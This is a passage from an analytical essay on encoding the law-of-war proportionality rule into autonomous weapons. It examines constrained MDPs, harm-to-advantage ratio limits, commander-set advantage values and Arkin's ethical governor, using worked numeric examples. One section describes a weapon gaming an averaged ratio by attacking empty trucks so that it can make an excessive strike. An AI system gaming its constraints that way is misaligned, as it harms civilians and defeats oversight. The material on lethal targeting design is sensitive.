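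Whether the weapon attacks D then depends on how much reward is still to come. D exceeds its ceiling by 1, so with k = 2 the factor is e⁻², or about 0.135. If C is still to come, attacking D gives 0.135 × (4 + 20) = 3.2, whereas holding fire and then attacking C gives 20, so the weapon does not attack D. If D is the last target of the mission, attacking it gives 0.135 × 4 = 0.54 and holding fire gives nothing, so the weapon attacks. Milosevic and colleagues say that their method provides no hard guarantee for individual actions.

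Action removal is therefore the better choice for enforcing a proportionality ceiling. The learned methods are mainly useful when engineers cannot tell in advance which actions are safe, or when the agent must avoid situations where no safe action remains. A weapon could use a learned method to plan its route and still run the proportionality check before firing.

### A limit on everything still to come

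Gan and Mandal's model, the *subprocess-constrained* MDP, limits the expected cost of everything that is still to come. An ordinary constrained MDP checks this only once, at the start. Gan and Mandal require it to hold again after every history the agent might experience, as if the process were starting afresh:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma^{k-t}c(s_k,a_k)\ \Big|\ s_0,a_0,\dots,s_t\Big]\le\theta(s_t)\quad\text{for every reachable history } s_0,a_0,\dots,s_t .$$

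The ceiling θ(s) depends on the current state but not on the action. One of the paper's motivating examples is a robot that enters a crowded area. The risk of a collision may have been acceptable on average when the robot set out, but people in the crowd need the risk to be acceptable from the moment the robot enters.

In an ordinary constrained MDP, a *stationary* policy, which depends only on the current state, can do as well as any other. Gan and Mandal show with a three-state example that this is no longer true when the ceiling depends on the state. The agent starts in s₁ or s₂ with equal probability and moves to s₃ in either case. At s₃ it chooses between action a, with reward 0 and cost 0, and action b, with reward 1 and cost 1. Then the process ends. The ceilings are θ(s₁) = 0 and θ(s₂) = θ(s₃) = 1.

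A stationary policy must treat s₃ the same way wherever the agent came from. If it chose b with any positive probability, the expected future cost at s₁ would be above zero and break the ceiling there, so it must always choose a and earns nothing. A policy that remembers the starting state can choose a after s₁ and b after s₂. It meets every ceiling and earns γ/2 on average, or 0.45 with γ = 0.9. Without this memory, letting the policy depend on time doesn't help, because the agent reaches s₃ at the same time from both starting states.

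A designer might accept the loss and look for the best stationary policy, since it is easier to store and explain. Gan and Mandal prove that finding this policy is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as a large class of problems that have no known fast general method. The problem stays hard even if the designer accepts a policy that is slightly worse than the best and goes slightly over each ceiling.

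Their proof turns a logic puzzle into a decision process. Each clause of the puzzle lists three conditions, such as "x₁ is true, or x₂ is true, or x₄ is false", and a solver has to find truth values that make at least one condition hold in every clause. The agent lands on a random clause, picks one of its conditions and moves to the state for that variable. Under the rewards and ceilings, it can collect the full reward only if its action there matches the condition it picked. A stationary policy has to act the same way at x₁ whichever clause it came from, so it gives x₁ a single truth value. Finding a good stationary policy would therefore show whether the puzzle has a solution. A policy with a memory can treat x₁ as true after one clause and false after another, so it doesn't have to solve the puzzle.

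Gan and Mandal compute policies with memory by *value-set iteration*. For each state, the algorithm keeps a set of pairs of future reward and future cost that might be achievable from there. Each set starts large enough to contain every achievable pair. The algorithm then repeatedly updates the sets, keeping only pairs that the agent could obtain by acting now and continuing with a pair from the next state's set, and whose cost is at most θ(s). The sets can only shrink, and they converge to exactly the pairs that policies within the ceilings can achieve.

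In the three-state example, the achievable pairs at s₃ range from (0, 0) for action a to (1, 1) for action b. One step earlier, at s₁ and s₂, they range from (0, 0) to (0.9, 0.9) because γ = 0.9. The ceiling at s₁ rules out every pair except (0, 0), while all of them remain allowed at s₂. An agent that starts in s₂ aims for (0.9, 0.9), so its target at s₃ is (1, 1) and it chooses b. If it starts in s₁, its target at s₃ is (0, 0) and it chooses a. The agent only has to remember its current target, however long the history.

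A practical version rounds the sets to a grid. Its policy's reward is within ε of that of the best policy that obeys every ceiling exactly, and it exceeds each ceiling by at most δ. For a fixed γ, the computing time is polynomial in the size of the problem, 1/ε and 1/δ. Even so, with γ = 0.9 and ε and δ both set to 0.1, the starting grid has about 16 million points for every state. Gan and Mandal's code avoids checking them all by searching for the corners of each set. Their published example has 4 states and 5 actions. The method also requires the probabilities of moving between states, which a designer would have to estimate for a battlefield.

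The method assumes that costs lie between −1 and 1, so the excess harm that the tolerance δ permits depends on how harms are scaled. If the most harmful single action has a harm of 20, the designer has to divide all harms by 20, and a δ of 0.1 then permits an excess of 2 in the original units. Lowering every ceiling by δ beforehand would compensate for this, except where the ceiling is zero, because expected harm cannot be negative.

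### Testing the fit

The ceiling θ(s) is the same for every target in a given situation. If C and D are both in view, any ceiling that allows C, with a harm of 4, also allows D, with a harm of 3. The designer can give each target its own ceiling by splitting each attack into two steps. The weapon first selects a target, which takes it to a new state with its own ceiling, and then decides whether to fire.

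A more serious problem is that the ceiling covers the rest of the mission. Suppose the weapon meets the four targets one at a time, and the designer uses the toy rule's ceilings as θ(s). We can ignore discounting, which makes little difference over four steps. If the order is A, B, C, D, the ceiling of 0.5 at A limits the total harm from all four attacks. The weapon then does best by attacking B half the time, for an advantage of 5 instead of 30.

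If the order is C, B, D, A, the weapon attacks both C and B. At D, the expected harm still to come must be at most 2. Attacking D causes a harm of 3, so the weapon attacks it with probability 2/3. The weapon again meets the limit only on average, by choosing at random, and it makes excessive attacks because of the order in which the targets appeared.

The memory that makes the problem tractable is also a legal drawback, because it lets the weapon's decision depend on the route it took. For example, s₃ might be a truck with two bystanders, which the weapon can reach through either a northern sector, where the ceiling is zero, or a southern one. The weapon spares the truck after coming through the north but attacks it after coming through the south, even though the harm and the advantage are the same. Anything about the route that did change them, such as a warning the weapon gave on the way,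 should be part of the state.

Chen and colleagues also let an agent's past affect its decisions by adding the remaining budget to the state. One of their examples is a robot with limited energy, which should act differently when its battery is low. But on the prevailing view of the proportionality rule, harm in earlier attacks does not affect decisions about later ones.

Gan and Mandal's model fits much better if the process is a single attack of linked strikes. In the example of the two bridges, suppose a commander caps expected harm at 4 at the start, 3 once the first bridge is down, and 0 if the first shot misses. The plan to attack the second bridge only after hitting the first has an expected harm of 3.6, which is within the first ceiling. After a hit, the remaining expected harm is 2, which is within the second. After a miss, the weapon has to stop, as Article 57(2)(b) requires. The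 weapon no longer needs a separate ceiling for each strike, which would have blocked the first strike.

### The duty to minimise harm

A weapon that never exceeds a correct harm ceiling can still carry out unlawful attacks. Article 57(2)(a)(ii) requires an attacker to take all feasible precautions in choosing the means and methods of attack to avoid, and in any event minimise, incidental harm. This duty applies in addition to the proportionality rule. If a feasible attack with a harm of 1 would achieve the same result, an attack with a harm of 4 is unlawful even if the ceiling is 10.

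An agent that maximises advantage under a ceiling has no reason to prefer less harm. Suppose the weapon can attack C in three ways:

| Way of attacking C | Harm h | Advantage m | Ceiling θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large bomb now | 4 | 20 | 10 |
| Small bomb now | 1 | 19 | 9.5 |
| Small bomb after dark | 0.5 | 15 | 7.5 |

All three are below their ceilings, and the agent chooses the large bomb, which causes four times as much harm as the small one for about 5 per cent more advantage. If the two bombs brought the same advantage, the agent could choose either. The breach cost is 0 in all three cases, which makes this worse because the agent's training contains no information about harm below the ceiling.

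The law doesn't automatically require the least harmful method. States commonly understand "feasible" to mean what is practically possible in the circumstances, taking military considerations into account. A commander might reasonably reject waiting until dark because it gives up a quarter of the advantage, but using the large bomb would be much harder to defend.

A designer can put a fixed weight, λ, on harm and let the agent maximise m − λh among the attacks that stay within their ceilings. Using the small bomb now is the best choice for any λ between 1/3 and 8. The designer must fix λ in advance, because a training rule tied to a budget could lower it to zero. The designer must also keep the ceilings. With λ = 1, attacking D scores 4 − 3 = 1, so the agent would attack it if it had no ceiling.

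Another option is to choose the target first and then use the least harmful method that keeps, say, 90 per cent of the best available advantage. This also selects the small bomb now. A commander may find the percentage easier to discuss than a numerical weight on harm, although the law specifies neither.

Neither approach works if the weapon's list of actions leaves out the less harmful method. Somebody has to load the small bomb, allow the weapon to wait, and give it a way to warn people nearby, as the Israeli military did before it struck al-Najjar's house in 2014. If the crew loads only large bombs, the weapon will attack C with a harm of 4 when the penalty per unit of harm is below 5, and hold fire when it is higher. A reviewer therefore has to compare the methods that were feasible for the mission with the ones the weapon could choose.

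## Limits on harm per unit of advantage

A ratio limit is a state-dependent limit that sets each ceiling, θ(s,a), to κ times the military advantage, m(s,a), so the single number κ determines every ceiling. The toy rule in the four-attack mission is a ratio limit with κ = 0.5.

*Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices* (Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, 2022) proposes a ratio limit for a hypothetical weapon that runs all the legal tests itself. *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law* (Zurek, Kwik and van Engers, 2023), a journal article, restates the design and changes some of the formulas. Neither paper tests the design on a targeting scenario or proposes a value for the limit.

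### The formula and its place in the system

The design follows the targeting cycle that NATO forces use. A commander analyses the goals, then the possible targets, then the weapons available, and afterwards assigns a weapon, carries out the attack and assesses the result. The ratio test belongs to the third step. It applies to a "decision", which is a combination of target, weapon, ammunition and delivery method. A decision d is legal if

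$$\frac{IH(d)}{MA(d)}\le p ,$$

and illegal otherwise. IH is the incidental harm, MA is the military advantage, and p is the ratio limit, so in the notation used here the test is h/m ≤ κ.

The first part of the software lists the available decisions, predicts their possible results, scores each result for harm and advantage, and averages the scores, weighted by probability. A model trained on scores from human annotators could do the scoring. The second part applies explicit tests to the averages. Besides the ratio test, it checks for banned weapons, compares each decision with the commander's minimum goals, and applies the duty to minimise harm and the Article 57(3) rule on choosing between targets. The software then ranks the decisions that pass every test by military advantage. It repeats the tests until the weapon fires, and it can skip the harm tests in places with no civilians, such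 as some underwater areas.

### The companion formulas

Kwik and colleagues' original ratio test is sound, at least for positive advantages. A designer would need to fix several faults in the surrounding formulas before using them.

For Article 57(3), the 2022 paper compares two targets. The system selects the first if their advantages are similar and the first causes less harm. Otherwise it selects the second, even when their advantages are very different, so the choice can depend on the order of the targets. Given C and then D from the four-attack mission, the system selects D, and given D and then C, it selects C. The journal version removes this fault by rejecting a target only if another has the same advantage and is better for civilians. However, this test requires equal advantage rather than "similar" advantage, so it rejects neither of two fuel depots worth 10 and 10.1, even if attacking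 one would cause five times as much harm as attacking the other.

The journal version also rewrites the ratio test. In place of harm, it uses a civilian value, Civ, which it describes as inversely proportional to harm. A decision passes if

$$MA(d)\le p\times Civ(d).$$

This looks reversed, because more advantage makes the test harder to pass. If Civ is 1/h, the test requires h times m to be at most p. That product is 1 for A, 10 for B, 12 for D and 80 for C. As p rises, A passes first, although it is the most excessive of the four. Any p that allows C also allows A and D. Translated correctly, the 2022 test requires MA times Civ to be at least 1/p.

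Vestner (2024), in *The Law of Targeting’s Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, quotes the same ordering from an earlier working paper by Zurek and others, in which harm is excessive if the level of the civilian values is lower than the military advantage. The reversal may therefore be more than a misprint. A weapon programmed with the formula as written would select militarily pointless attacks over valuable ones.

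Averaging the inverse of harm also hides risk. Suppose an attack is equally likely to cause a harm of 1 or 9, so its expected harm is 5. The average of 1/1 and 1/9 is 0.56, which is also the civilian value of an attack certain to cause a harm of 1.8. The 2022 formula avoids this by using h directly.

Both versions apply the duty to minimise harm by selecting the decision with the lowest harm per unit of advantage. Kwik and colleagues note that a commander may reject a precaution that gives up too much advantage, and a ratio is one way to express that trade-off. But choosing the lowest ratio can mean choosing the more harmful attack. An attack with a harm of 4 and an advantage of 50 has a ratio of 0.08, so it is chosen over one with a harm of 1 and an advantage of 10, whose ratio is 0.1. An attack with four times the harm of another is chosen whenever it brings more than four times the advantage.

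If the commander needs the full advantage of 50, the more harmful attack may be reasonable. If an advantage of 10 is enough for the operation, the duty favors the less harmful attack. The formula gives the same answer in both cases because it doesn't include how much advantage the commander needs.

The formula can also be too cautious. Of the three ways of attacking C in the previous section, the large bomb has a ratio of 0.2, the small bomb 0.053, and the small bomb after dark 0.033. The formula therefore selects the attack after dark, which gives up a quarter of the advantage, and a commander could reasonably refuse to do that. Any attack with no expected harm has a ratio of zero, so the formula also ranks shooting at an empty hut above all three.

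Combining the tests can also rule out every target. In the journal version, a decision must pass all the tests, and the minimisation test compares it with every available decision, including those that fail the other tests. Suppose all four targets are available and the commander's goal is an advantage of at least 15. B has the best ratio but falls short of the goal. C meets the goal and is lawful under the toy rule, but fails the minimisation test because B has a better ratio. No target passes every test, so the weapon holds fire. A designer can avoid this by applying the other tests first and then comparing only different ways of attacking the same target.

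### Each attack, the total or the average

A designer who adopts a ratio limit must also decide whether it applies to each attack's ratio, to total harm divided by total advantage, or to the average of the individual ratios. In the four-attack mission with κ = 0.5, these versions allow different attacks.

Applying the limit to each attack separately gives the toy rule, which allows B (0.1) and C (0.2) and blocks A (1) and D (0.75). The table compares the other two versions of the limit for different sets of attacks.

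| Attacks carried out | Total advantage | Total harm ÷ total advantage | Average of the ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| B and C | 30 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| A, B and C | 31 | 0.19 | 0.43 |
| B, C and D | 34 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| All four | 35 | 0.26 | 0.51 |

The four attacks together easily pass a limit on total harm per unit of total advantage, because B and C bring enough advantage relative to their harm to offset A and D. An agent that maximises advantage therefore makes all four.

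The full set narrowly fails the test on the average of ratios. The agent can pass by dropping A, which loses only 1 unit of advantage and leaves D in the set. It could also keep A and add a harmless attack. Shooting at an empty truck, with no harm and an advantage of 0.1, has a ratio of zero and lowers the average of the five ratios to 0.41. The average gives this trivial attack the same weight as C, so a weapon could learn to look for empty trucks so that it is allowed to make an excessive attack.

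Only the per-attack version follows the proportionality rule. The totals version is correct within a single attack of linked strikes. In the two-bridge example, the first strike alone has a ratio of 2/0.5 = 4, but the two strikes together have a ratio of 4/10 = 0.4, which passes. The designer must therefore add up harm and advantage within each attack, never across attacks.

Winter (2018), in *Autonomous Weapons in Humanitarian Law*, favours counting the advantage of a whole operation, as many states have declared they do, provided that the harm of the whole operation counts too, including its long-term effects on civilians' physical and mental health. On this view, counting both over the whole operation would not weaken the protection of civilians. It is certainly better than counting only the advantage that way. But in the four-attack mission the comparison already includes all the harm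 and all the advantage, and A and D still pass. Counting over more attacks creates more chances for one attack's advantage to offset another's harm.

### Why the totals version is tempting

The totals version is popular with the mathematics, so to speak, because it needs no new solution method. As long as total advantage is positive, requiring total harm to be at most κ times total advantage is the same as requiring

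$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \big(h(s_t,a_t)-\kappa\, m(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big]\le 0 .$$

This is an ordinary constrained MDP with cost h − κm and a budget of zero. Any standard solver can handle it.

With κ = 0.5, the costs are 0.5 for A, −4 for B, −6 for C and 1 for D. A budget of zero still allows excessive attacks, because the negative costs of lawful attacks can offset their positive costs. One attack on B offsets four attacks like D. The five attacks together have a harm of 13 and an advantage of 26, which is exactly the permitted ratio, even though four of them are excessive.

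The constraint does fix some of the faults of a fixed budget. In the rich mission, every attack is lawful and earns credit, so the weapon makes all six. In the poor mission, neither A nor D earns any credit, so the weapon attacks neither. The Lagrangian shows why lawful attacks are safe from this limit. With a multiplier λ, the agent receives

$$m-\lambda(h-\kappa m)=(1+\lambda\kappa)\,m-\lambda h ,$$

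so it attacks when m/h is above λ/(1 + λκ). With κ = 0.5, this threshold approaches 2 as λ grows but never exceeds it, and 2 is what the toy rule requires. When attacks are independent, the totals version can therefore err only by being too permissive.

The limit lets a weapon make more unlawful attacks if it also makes more lawful ones, either on other targets in the same mission or, when the limit is an average over missions, in other missions. Suppose half the missions are rich and half are poor. The attacks in a rich mission earn a credit of 30, and attacking A and D in a poor mission uses 1.5. The average is far below zero, so the weapon now makes both excessive attacks in every poor mission.

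Setting the cost to the larger of zero and h − κm fixes this, because lawful attacks then earn no credit. The costs become 0.5 for A, 0 for B and C, and 1 for D, so only B and C pass with a budget of zero.

Unlike a cost of 1 per breach, this cost also measures how large a breach is. In the previous section, a small budget for breaches led the weapon to attack the very harmful target E instead of D. E's harm exceeds its ceiling by 20, so attacking E now has a cost of 20. Its advantage is 60, which is 3 units of advantage per unit of cost, while D brings 4. With a budget of 0.1, the weapon would attack D instead, which is still unlawful but much less harmful.

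### A scale for advantage

Dividing harm by advantage makes sense only if the advantage scale has a true zero. Twenty kilograms is twice as heavy as 10 because weight has a true zero, but 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10 because the Celsius scale lacks one.

Suppose staff officers rate advantage on a form whose lowest score, for no advantage, is 1. Every score is then 1 too high. A's advantage becomes 2, its ratio drops to 0.5, and it passes. If the lowest score is 2, D passes as well. The order of the targets and the differences between their scores stay the same, so an officer checking the form might see nothing wrong.

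Ranking the targets by advantage is not enough either. Squaring all four advantages keeps the targets in the same order, but it raises D's advantage from 4 to 16 and lowers its ratio of harm to advantage from 0.75 to 0.19.

The unit also has to be the same for every kind of target. If the air staff scores targets out of 20 and the naval staff scores similar targets out of 100, the same κ allows five times as much harm for the naval staff's targets. The staffs can keep different scales if each has its own κ, but then someone has to work out how the scales correspond.

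Zurek and colleagues acknowledge that this is a large assumption. They write that a human commander does not need to express either quantity in numbers, but software does, and those numbers must be formally comparable. They treat advantage and civilian welfare as "values" that a result can satisfy to some degree, and assume for the sake of discussion that a real number can represent that degree.

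The model that Vestner describes calculates advantage as a weighted combination of ground gained, disruption of the enemy's activities, diversion of its resources and attention, loss of the target's usefulness to the enemy, lower enemy morale, the safety of the attacker's own forces, and the protection of civilians. Lawyers disagree about whether the last two count, and a state that leaves them out will calculate less advantage for the same attacks. If it adopted an ally's wider definition of advantage but kept its own κ, its weapons could cause more harm even though no one had decided to allow it.

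Harm needs a common scale too. All commanders would prefer 5 civilian deaths to 10, as Zurek and colleagues point out, but it is less clear whether a health worker's death is graver than a farmer's, or whether destroying a museum and its art is worse than destroying a hotel with civilians inside. The law requires deaths, injuries and damage to go into the same comparison, so this problem would exist even if everyone agreed about m.

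Newton and May, whom Winter quotes, suggest measuring advantage in lives saved. The scale then has a true zero and the same unit as civilian deaths, so κ becomes the number of civilian deaths allowed per life saved. This doesn't settle how to compare one death with a dozen prevented injuries. For that, Winter draws on the philosopher Jeremy Bentham's proposal to measure pleasures and pains by their intensity, duration, certainty and four other dimensions. People would set the values before deployment, and the weapon would apply them. Winter also points out that governments already assign monetary values to lives. In 2016, the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $9.6 million.

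That figure helps an agency decide how much to spend on preventing a death, not how many deaths a bridge is worth. Measuring advantage in lives saved works best when the threat is immediate, such as a gun firing on a village. If the lives counted are those of the attacker's soldiers, a disputed part of military advantage becomes the whole of it. Air supremacy saves lives only through later operations, so someone would have to predict those operations and what would have happened without them. And an attack that brings victory a week closer might save thousands of lives on paper, but crediting the attack with those lives means counting victory as an advantage, which the experts warned about.

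### Advantage near zero and below it

The ratio of harm to advantage becomes unstable when the advantage is close to zero. An attack with a harm of 0.1 has a ratio of 0.5 if its advantage is 0.2, but 10 if its advantage is 0.01. If the advantage is zero, the ratio is undefined.

For a per-attack limit, the designer can avoid division by writing the test as h ≤ κm. An error of 0.1 in the advantage then moves the harm ceiling by only 0.05, however small the advantage is. The average of ratios cannot avoid the division. If a fifth attack with a harm of 0.1 and an advantage of 0.01 joins the original four, the average rises from 0.51 to 2.41, although total harm rises by only about 1 per cent.

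Multiplying out the ratio still allows an attack with no harm and no advantage, since 0 ≤ 0. Zurek and colleagues rule out such attacks with the commander's minimum goals, which exclude attacks with negligible advantage even if they are proportionate and cause very little harm. This is sensible, but someone also has to choose the minimum.

Negative advantage is more dangerous. It can arise when an attack hurts the attacker's own operation, for example by destroying a bridge that friendly troops need. An attack with a harm of 3 and an advantage of −2 has a ratio of −1.5, which is below 0.5, so it passes the division test. The minimisation formula would even rank it above every lawful attack, because it has the lowest ratio. It fails the multiplied version, because its harm of 3 is greater than 0.5 × −2, or −1.

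*Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (2025) simulates a team of people and software that spends an hour planning how to suppress an air-defence network without firing on it. The team weighs the advantage against the harm from cutting off civilians' fibre connections. When the environment is very uncertain, the modelled advantage drops sharply below zero while the harm stays high. The advantage in that model depends partly on how much authority the team delegates, so the drop is weak evidence about real operations. But a test that divides harm by advantage would mishandle such a result, and a reviewer can check for this fault by entering a negative advantage.

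### One ratio for every level of harm

With a single κ, doubling the advantage always doubles the harm allowed. At κ = 0.5, an advantage of 20 permits a harm of 10, and an advantage of 2,000 permits a harm of 1,000. The treaty's phrase "in relation to" requires a comparison of harm with advantage, but it doesn't require the same maximum ratio at every level of advantage.

The ICRC's 1987 commentary suggested an absolute limit on civilian losses, whatever the advantage. Vestner reports heavy criticism of this view, including the objection that it confuses "excessive" with "extensive". If the commentary is right, the designer has to add a fixed cap to the ratio, making the ceiling the smaller of κm and some number H. If the critics are right, a state can still adopt the cap as policy. The cap would also limit the harm allowed when the advantage estimate is badly inflated.

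The limit could instead become stricter as advantage grows. For example, the designer might allow 0.5 units of harm for each of the first 10 units of advantage and 0.25 for each unit after that. An attack with an advantage of 20 then has a harm ceiling of 7.5 rather than 10, and C still passes.

But the way the designer divides an operation into attacks matters more under a curved limit. Two separate attacks with an advantage of 10 each have ceilings of 5, or 10 in total, whereas a single attack with an advantage of 20 has a ceiling of 7.5. Under a straight-line limit, the total is 10 either way, although combining the attacks still lets a strike under its limit offset one over its limit. A designer who uses a curve needs a firm definition of an attack, or planners could gain extra permitted harm by splitting an operation into more attacks.

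### The dispute over putting proportionality into numbers

Vestner calls Gillard's view that no formula can make the comparison very common. The US Department of Defense's *Law of War Manual* says only that the comparison does not necessarily lend itself to quantitative analysis, since it is often between "unlike quantities and values". Another objection is moral, that nobody can or should define the value of a person's life mathematically. A κ of 0.5 does something close to this. If one death counts as one unit of harm, it fixes the advantage required for that death at 2 units before anyone knows who will die or why.

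But commanders already make these comparisons whenever they approve an attack with expected civilian deaths, because they accept some harm for some advantage. Zurek and colleagues add that a commander who bombs a hotel where the enemy's high command is meeting doesn't have to explain the weight given to each additional officer killed or waiter injured. The commander only has to state the expected harm and advantage and show that the balance was not unreasonable. Since equally reasonable commanders may disagree, software doesn't have to find a single correct answer either.

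This reply works only if commanders are roughly consistent. Suppose a commander in the four-attack mission approves B and C and refuses A and D. Any κ from 0.2 to just below 0.75 reproduces those decisions. If a second commander also approves D, any κ from 0.75 to just below 1 fits. Although the two disagree about D, a weapon with κ = 0.5 makes only attacks that both would approve. If a third commander approves D and refuses C, no κ fits. Either that commander is inconsistent, or h and m leave out something that matters to the decision.

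Critics of quantification expect the last case to be common, and defenders expect it to be rare. Researchers could test this by giving each commander many scenarios and checking whether a single κ fits that commander's answers. Winter cites Newton and May's claim that proportionality has a core that "has remained fixed for generations". Research presented to the Quebec experts found widely differing reactions, which is evidence against a broad consensus. It doesn't show whether each person was consistent, or whether people disagreed about the advantage or about the acceptable ratio.

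Michael Schmitt, whom Winter quotes, finds that people broadly agree about cases at the two extremes and that the cases in between are difficult. A designer could therefore use two limits. With limits of 0.15 and 0.6, the weapon could attack B, would not attack A or D, and would refer C to a commander. If it could not reach the commander, it would hold fire. The weapon would miss some lawful attacks, but it would use the formula only where people are most likely to agree with it.

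Winter sees an advantage in settling the numbers beforehand. Lawyers, officers and ethicists could set them without personal danger or the confusion of battle, and states could agree to give civilian harm more weight than the law requires. This would make decisions more consistent, but a wrong rule would repeat the same errors. With κ = 1, for example, the weapon would make all four attacks every time.

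Vestner mostly predicts that armed forces will quantify "excessive", rather than arguing that they should. If they use AI for proportionality assessments, they will have to do so in one way or another, and allies that share their methods may gradually make the law itself more precise. States might resist because vague law leaves them more freedom. If Vestner is right, a κ that engineers chose to make a weapon work could influence how commanders judge attacks that involve no AI.

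The objection is strong against the claim that h ≤ κm *is* the proportionality rule. It is weaker against using the inequality as a ceiling, because a weapon that fires without a human decision applies some limit even if its designer never wrote one down, and a reviewer can at least test a written limit. Someone who rejects any number can still keep the weapon away from civilians or leave the proportionality decision to a person. The design of Zurek and colleagues allows the second option because each test is a separate module, so a commander could delegate only the duty to minimise harm.

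The separate modules also show that the ratio solves little of the problem. A log might show that the weapon divided a harm of 4 by an advantage of 20 to get 0.2, which is below the limit of 0.5. An investigator could check every step and still not know why the advantage was 20. Zurek and colleagues place the main difficulty in evaluating harm and advantage, not in balancing them afterwards.

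## Advantage values set by commanders

A ratio limit needs a value for the military advantage, m(s,a), of every attack the weapon might make, and several proposals have people set these values in advance. They can set the advantage and let the software multiply it by κ, or they can set the permitted harm, θ, for each kind of target. The second method is simpler to use but harder to review. If θ for a tank rises from 1 to 2, a reviewer can't tell whether the staff now see more advantage in destroying tanks or are now willing to accept more deaths for the same advantage.

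### A base maximum for each type of target

Schmitt and Thurnher propose that people set the permitted harm. The weapon would have a base maximum, X, for each type of target, and a person would first have to determine that X generally complies with the proportionality rule. They admit that choosing X is very subjective, but argue that the law requires human commanders only to be reasonable and should not require more of machines.

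Because advantage depends on context, they offer two versions. In the first, X is fixed at a very conservative value. Their example is one civilian per tank, which they consider generally reasonable in intense fighting. If destroying a tank no longer justifies even one civilian death, the commander should not use the weapon.

In the second version, staff could set X before launch to suit the current situation or change it remotely while the weapon is searching for targets. Schmitt and Thurnher also expected later weapons to adjust X themselves, using variables that people specified, such as the number of tanks in a group. In 2013 they thought it unlikely that machines would soon assess advantage well on their own.

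A ceiling that adjusts itself can reach a value nobody intended. Suppose the ceiling X starts at 1, and the staff allow 2 more for a tank in a large group and 2 more for one heading towards the front, so a tank that meets both conditions has a ceiling of 5. Each adjustment may be reasonable on its own, but someone also has to approve the combination, because the group's heading may be what makes it a threat.

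### Arkin's ethical governor

The roboticist Ronald Arkin had already built a prototype, which he called an ethical governor, that linked permitted harm to the target's importance. He described it in his 2009 book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*. The governor checks each attack that the rest of the robot's software proposes and blocks any that would break a coded rule. It also looks for a weapon and release position that would achieve the military purpose with little civilian harm. The amount of harm it accepts depends on the target's military necessity, which it takes as an input.

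Arkin and his colleagues tested the governor in simulation. In one scenario, an unmanned aircraft found enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery, and the governor withheld fire because the cemetery was a protected site. A test like this can show that the software follows its rules, but not that a necessity rating is right, because the rating comes from outside the software.

Zając (2023) notes that Arkin also proposed a five-by-four matrix for comparing harm with advantage. Wright's smaller matrix rates each as marginal, moderate or substantial. An attack with substantial advantage and marginal harm is proportionate, and one with marginal advantage and substantial harm is excessive. If both have the same rating, Wright considers the attack proportionate but advises against it in a counterinsurgency. Zając objects that such a matrix only moves the vagueness, since people who disagreed about what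 counts as "excessive" can now disagree about what counts as "moderate".

### Price tags for military hardware

Zając writes about the ethics of proportionality but uses the legal rule as its basic formulation. He thinks software can estimate harm, but that judging whether the harm is excessive takes human-level intelligence. He therefore asks when people can make that judgement in advance, and gives three kinds of mission in which the weapon would not have to make it.

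The first is a mission with no civilians nearby, which covers almost all air combat, most naval combat, and some fighting in deserts, jungles and polar regions. The second is a strike on a specific target that a commander has chosen. The commander sets a limit on acceptable harm, and the weapon compares its harm estimate with that limit. Zając thinks this differs little from sending a human pilot with the same instructions, because pilots often don't know how a target fits into the wider plan.

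Zając uses "price tags" in his third case, where a weapon searches a particular sector for a particular period and attacks any enemy tank, artillery piece or air-defence system it finds. Every few days, commanders and their staff decide how many civilian lives it is worth losing to destroy a typical target of each class in that sector. Zając would not use price tags for buildings, important individuals or other targets whose value depends on strategy, because these need separate judgements.

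The value commanders set for a target covers only the advantage of wearing down the enemy by destroying a piece of equipment. A tank that also blocks the main road of an offensive is worth more, but the weapon can't detect this, so Zając sets the additional value to zero. The weapon therefore usually underestimates the advantage, which makes it more cautious than a human crew would be.

This argument fails when a target is worth less than the value commanders assigned to it. Zając discusses an enemy about to surrender, a unit cut off on an unimportant island, and broken or abandoned equipment. He thinks weapons are likely to misidentify abandoned tanks as working ones, and that commanders have to allow for this.

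A commander could account for abandoned tanks by averaging. Suppose a working tank is worth 4, an abandoned one is worth 0.2 because the enemy might recover it, and one tank in five is abandoned. The average advantage is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 3.24. With κ = 0.5, the limit on expected harm should then fall from 2 to 1.62, which rules out an attack with an expected harm of 1.8. But if the weapon could tell the two kinds of tank apart by watching for ten minutes, the duty to take feasible precautions may require it to watch, even with the lower limit.

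### When the front changes

The proposals differ most when a value goes out of date. Suppose a weapon takes off on a twelve-hour search for enemy tanks. The figures are again invented, and κ is 0.5.

| Hour | What happens | Advantage of destroying a tank | Correct harm ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Launch, while enemy tanks are attacking friendly troops | 8 | 4 |
| 2 | The weapon finds a tank; expected harm 3 | 8 | 4 |
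| 3 | The data link fails | 8 | 4 |
| 6 | The enemy attack collapses and the tanks withdraw | 2 | 1 |
| 8 | The weapon finds another tank; expected harm 3 | 2 | 1 |

The weapon should attack the tank at hour 2 and spare the one at hour 8, although the expected harm is the same.

| How people set the value | Ceiling at hour 2 | Ceiling at hour 8 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative base maximum | 1 | 1 | forgoes the lawful attack |
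| Set for the situation at launch | 4 | 4 | makes the excessive attack |
| Adjusted remotely | 4 | 4 | makes the excessive attack |
| Adjusted by the weapon from the tank's heading | 4 | 1 if the tank is driving away, otherwise 4 | depends on the tank |
| Price tag for attrition alone | 1 | 1 | forgoes the lawful attack |

Headquarters cannot adjust the ceiling remotely because it learns of the collapse three hours after losing contact. Arkin's governor would fail in the same way if someone had entered the necessity rating at launch. The weapon can adjust the ceiling correctly only if its sensors can detect the change. When a retreating tank stops to refuel, its movement no longer shows that it is retreating, so the weapon could easily keep the ceiling at 4.

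The two cautious methods avoid the excessive attack, but only because the tank is still worth 2. If the enemy had surrendered at hour 6, the correct ceiling would be zero, but both methods would still allow an attack with a harm of 1. Zając replies that human soldiers out of contact also miss news of a surrender, and that nobody can require them to act on what they don't know. But a pilot may notice white flags or crews walking away from their tanks, signs that a weapon might not recognise. The commander also knew at launch that the link could fail, and could have planned for it.

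### Keeping the values current

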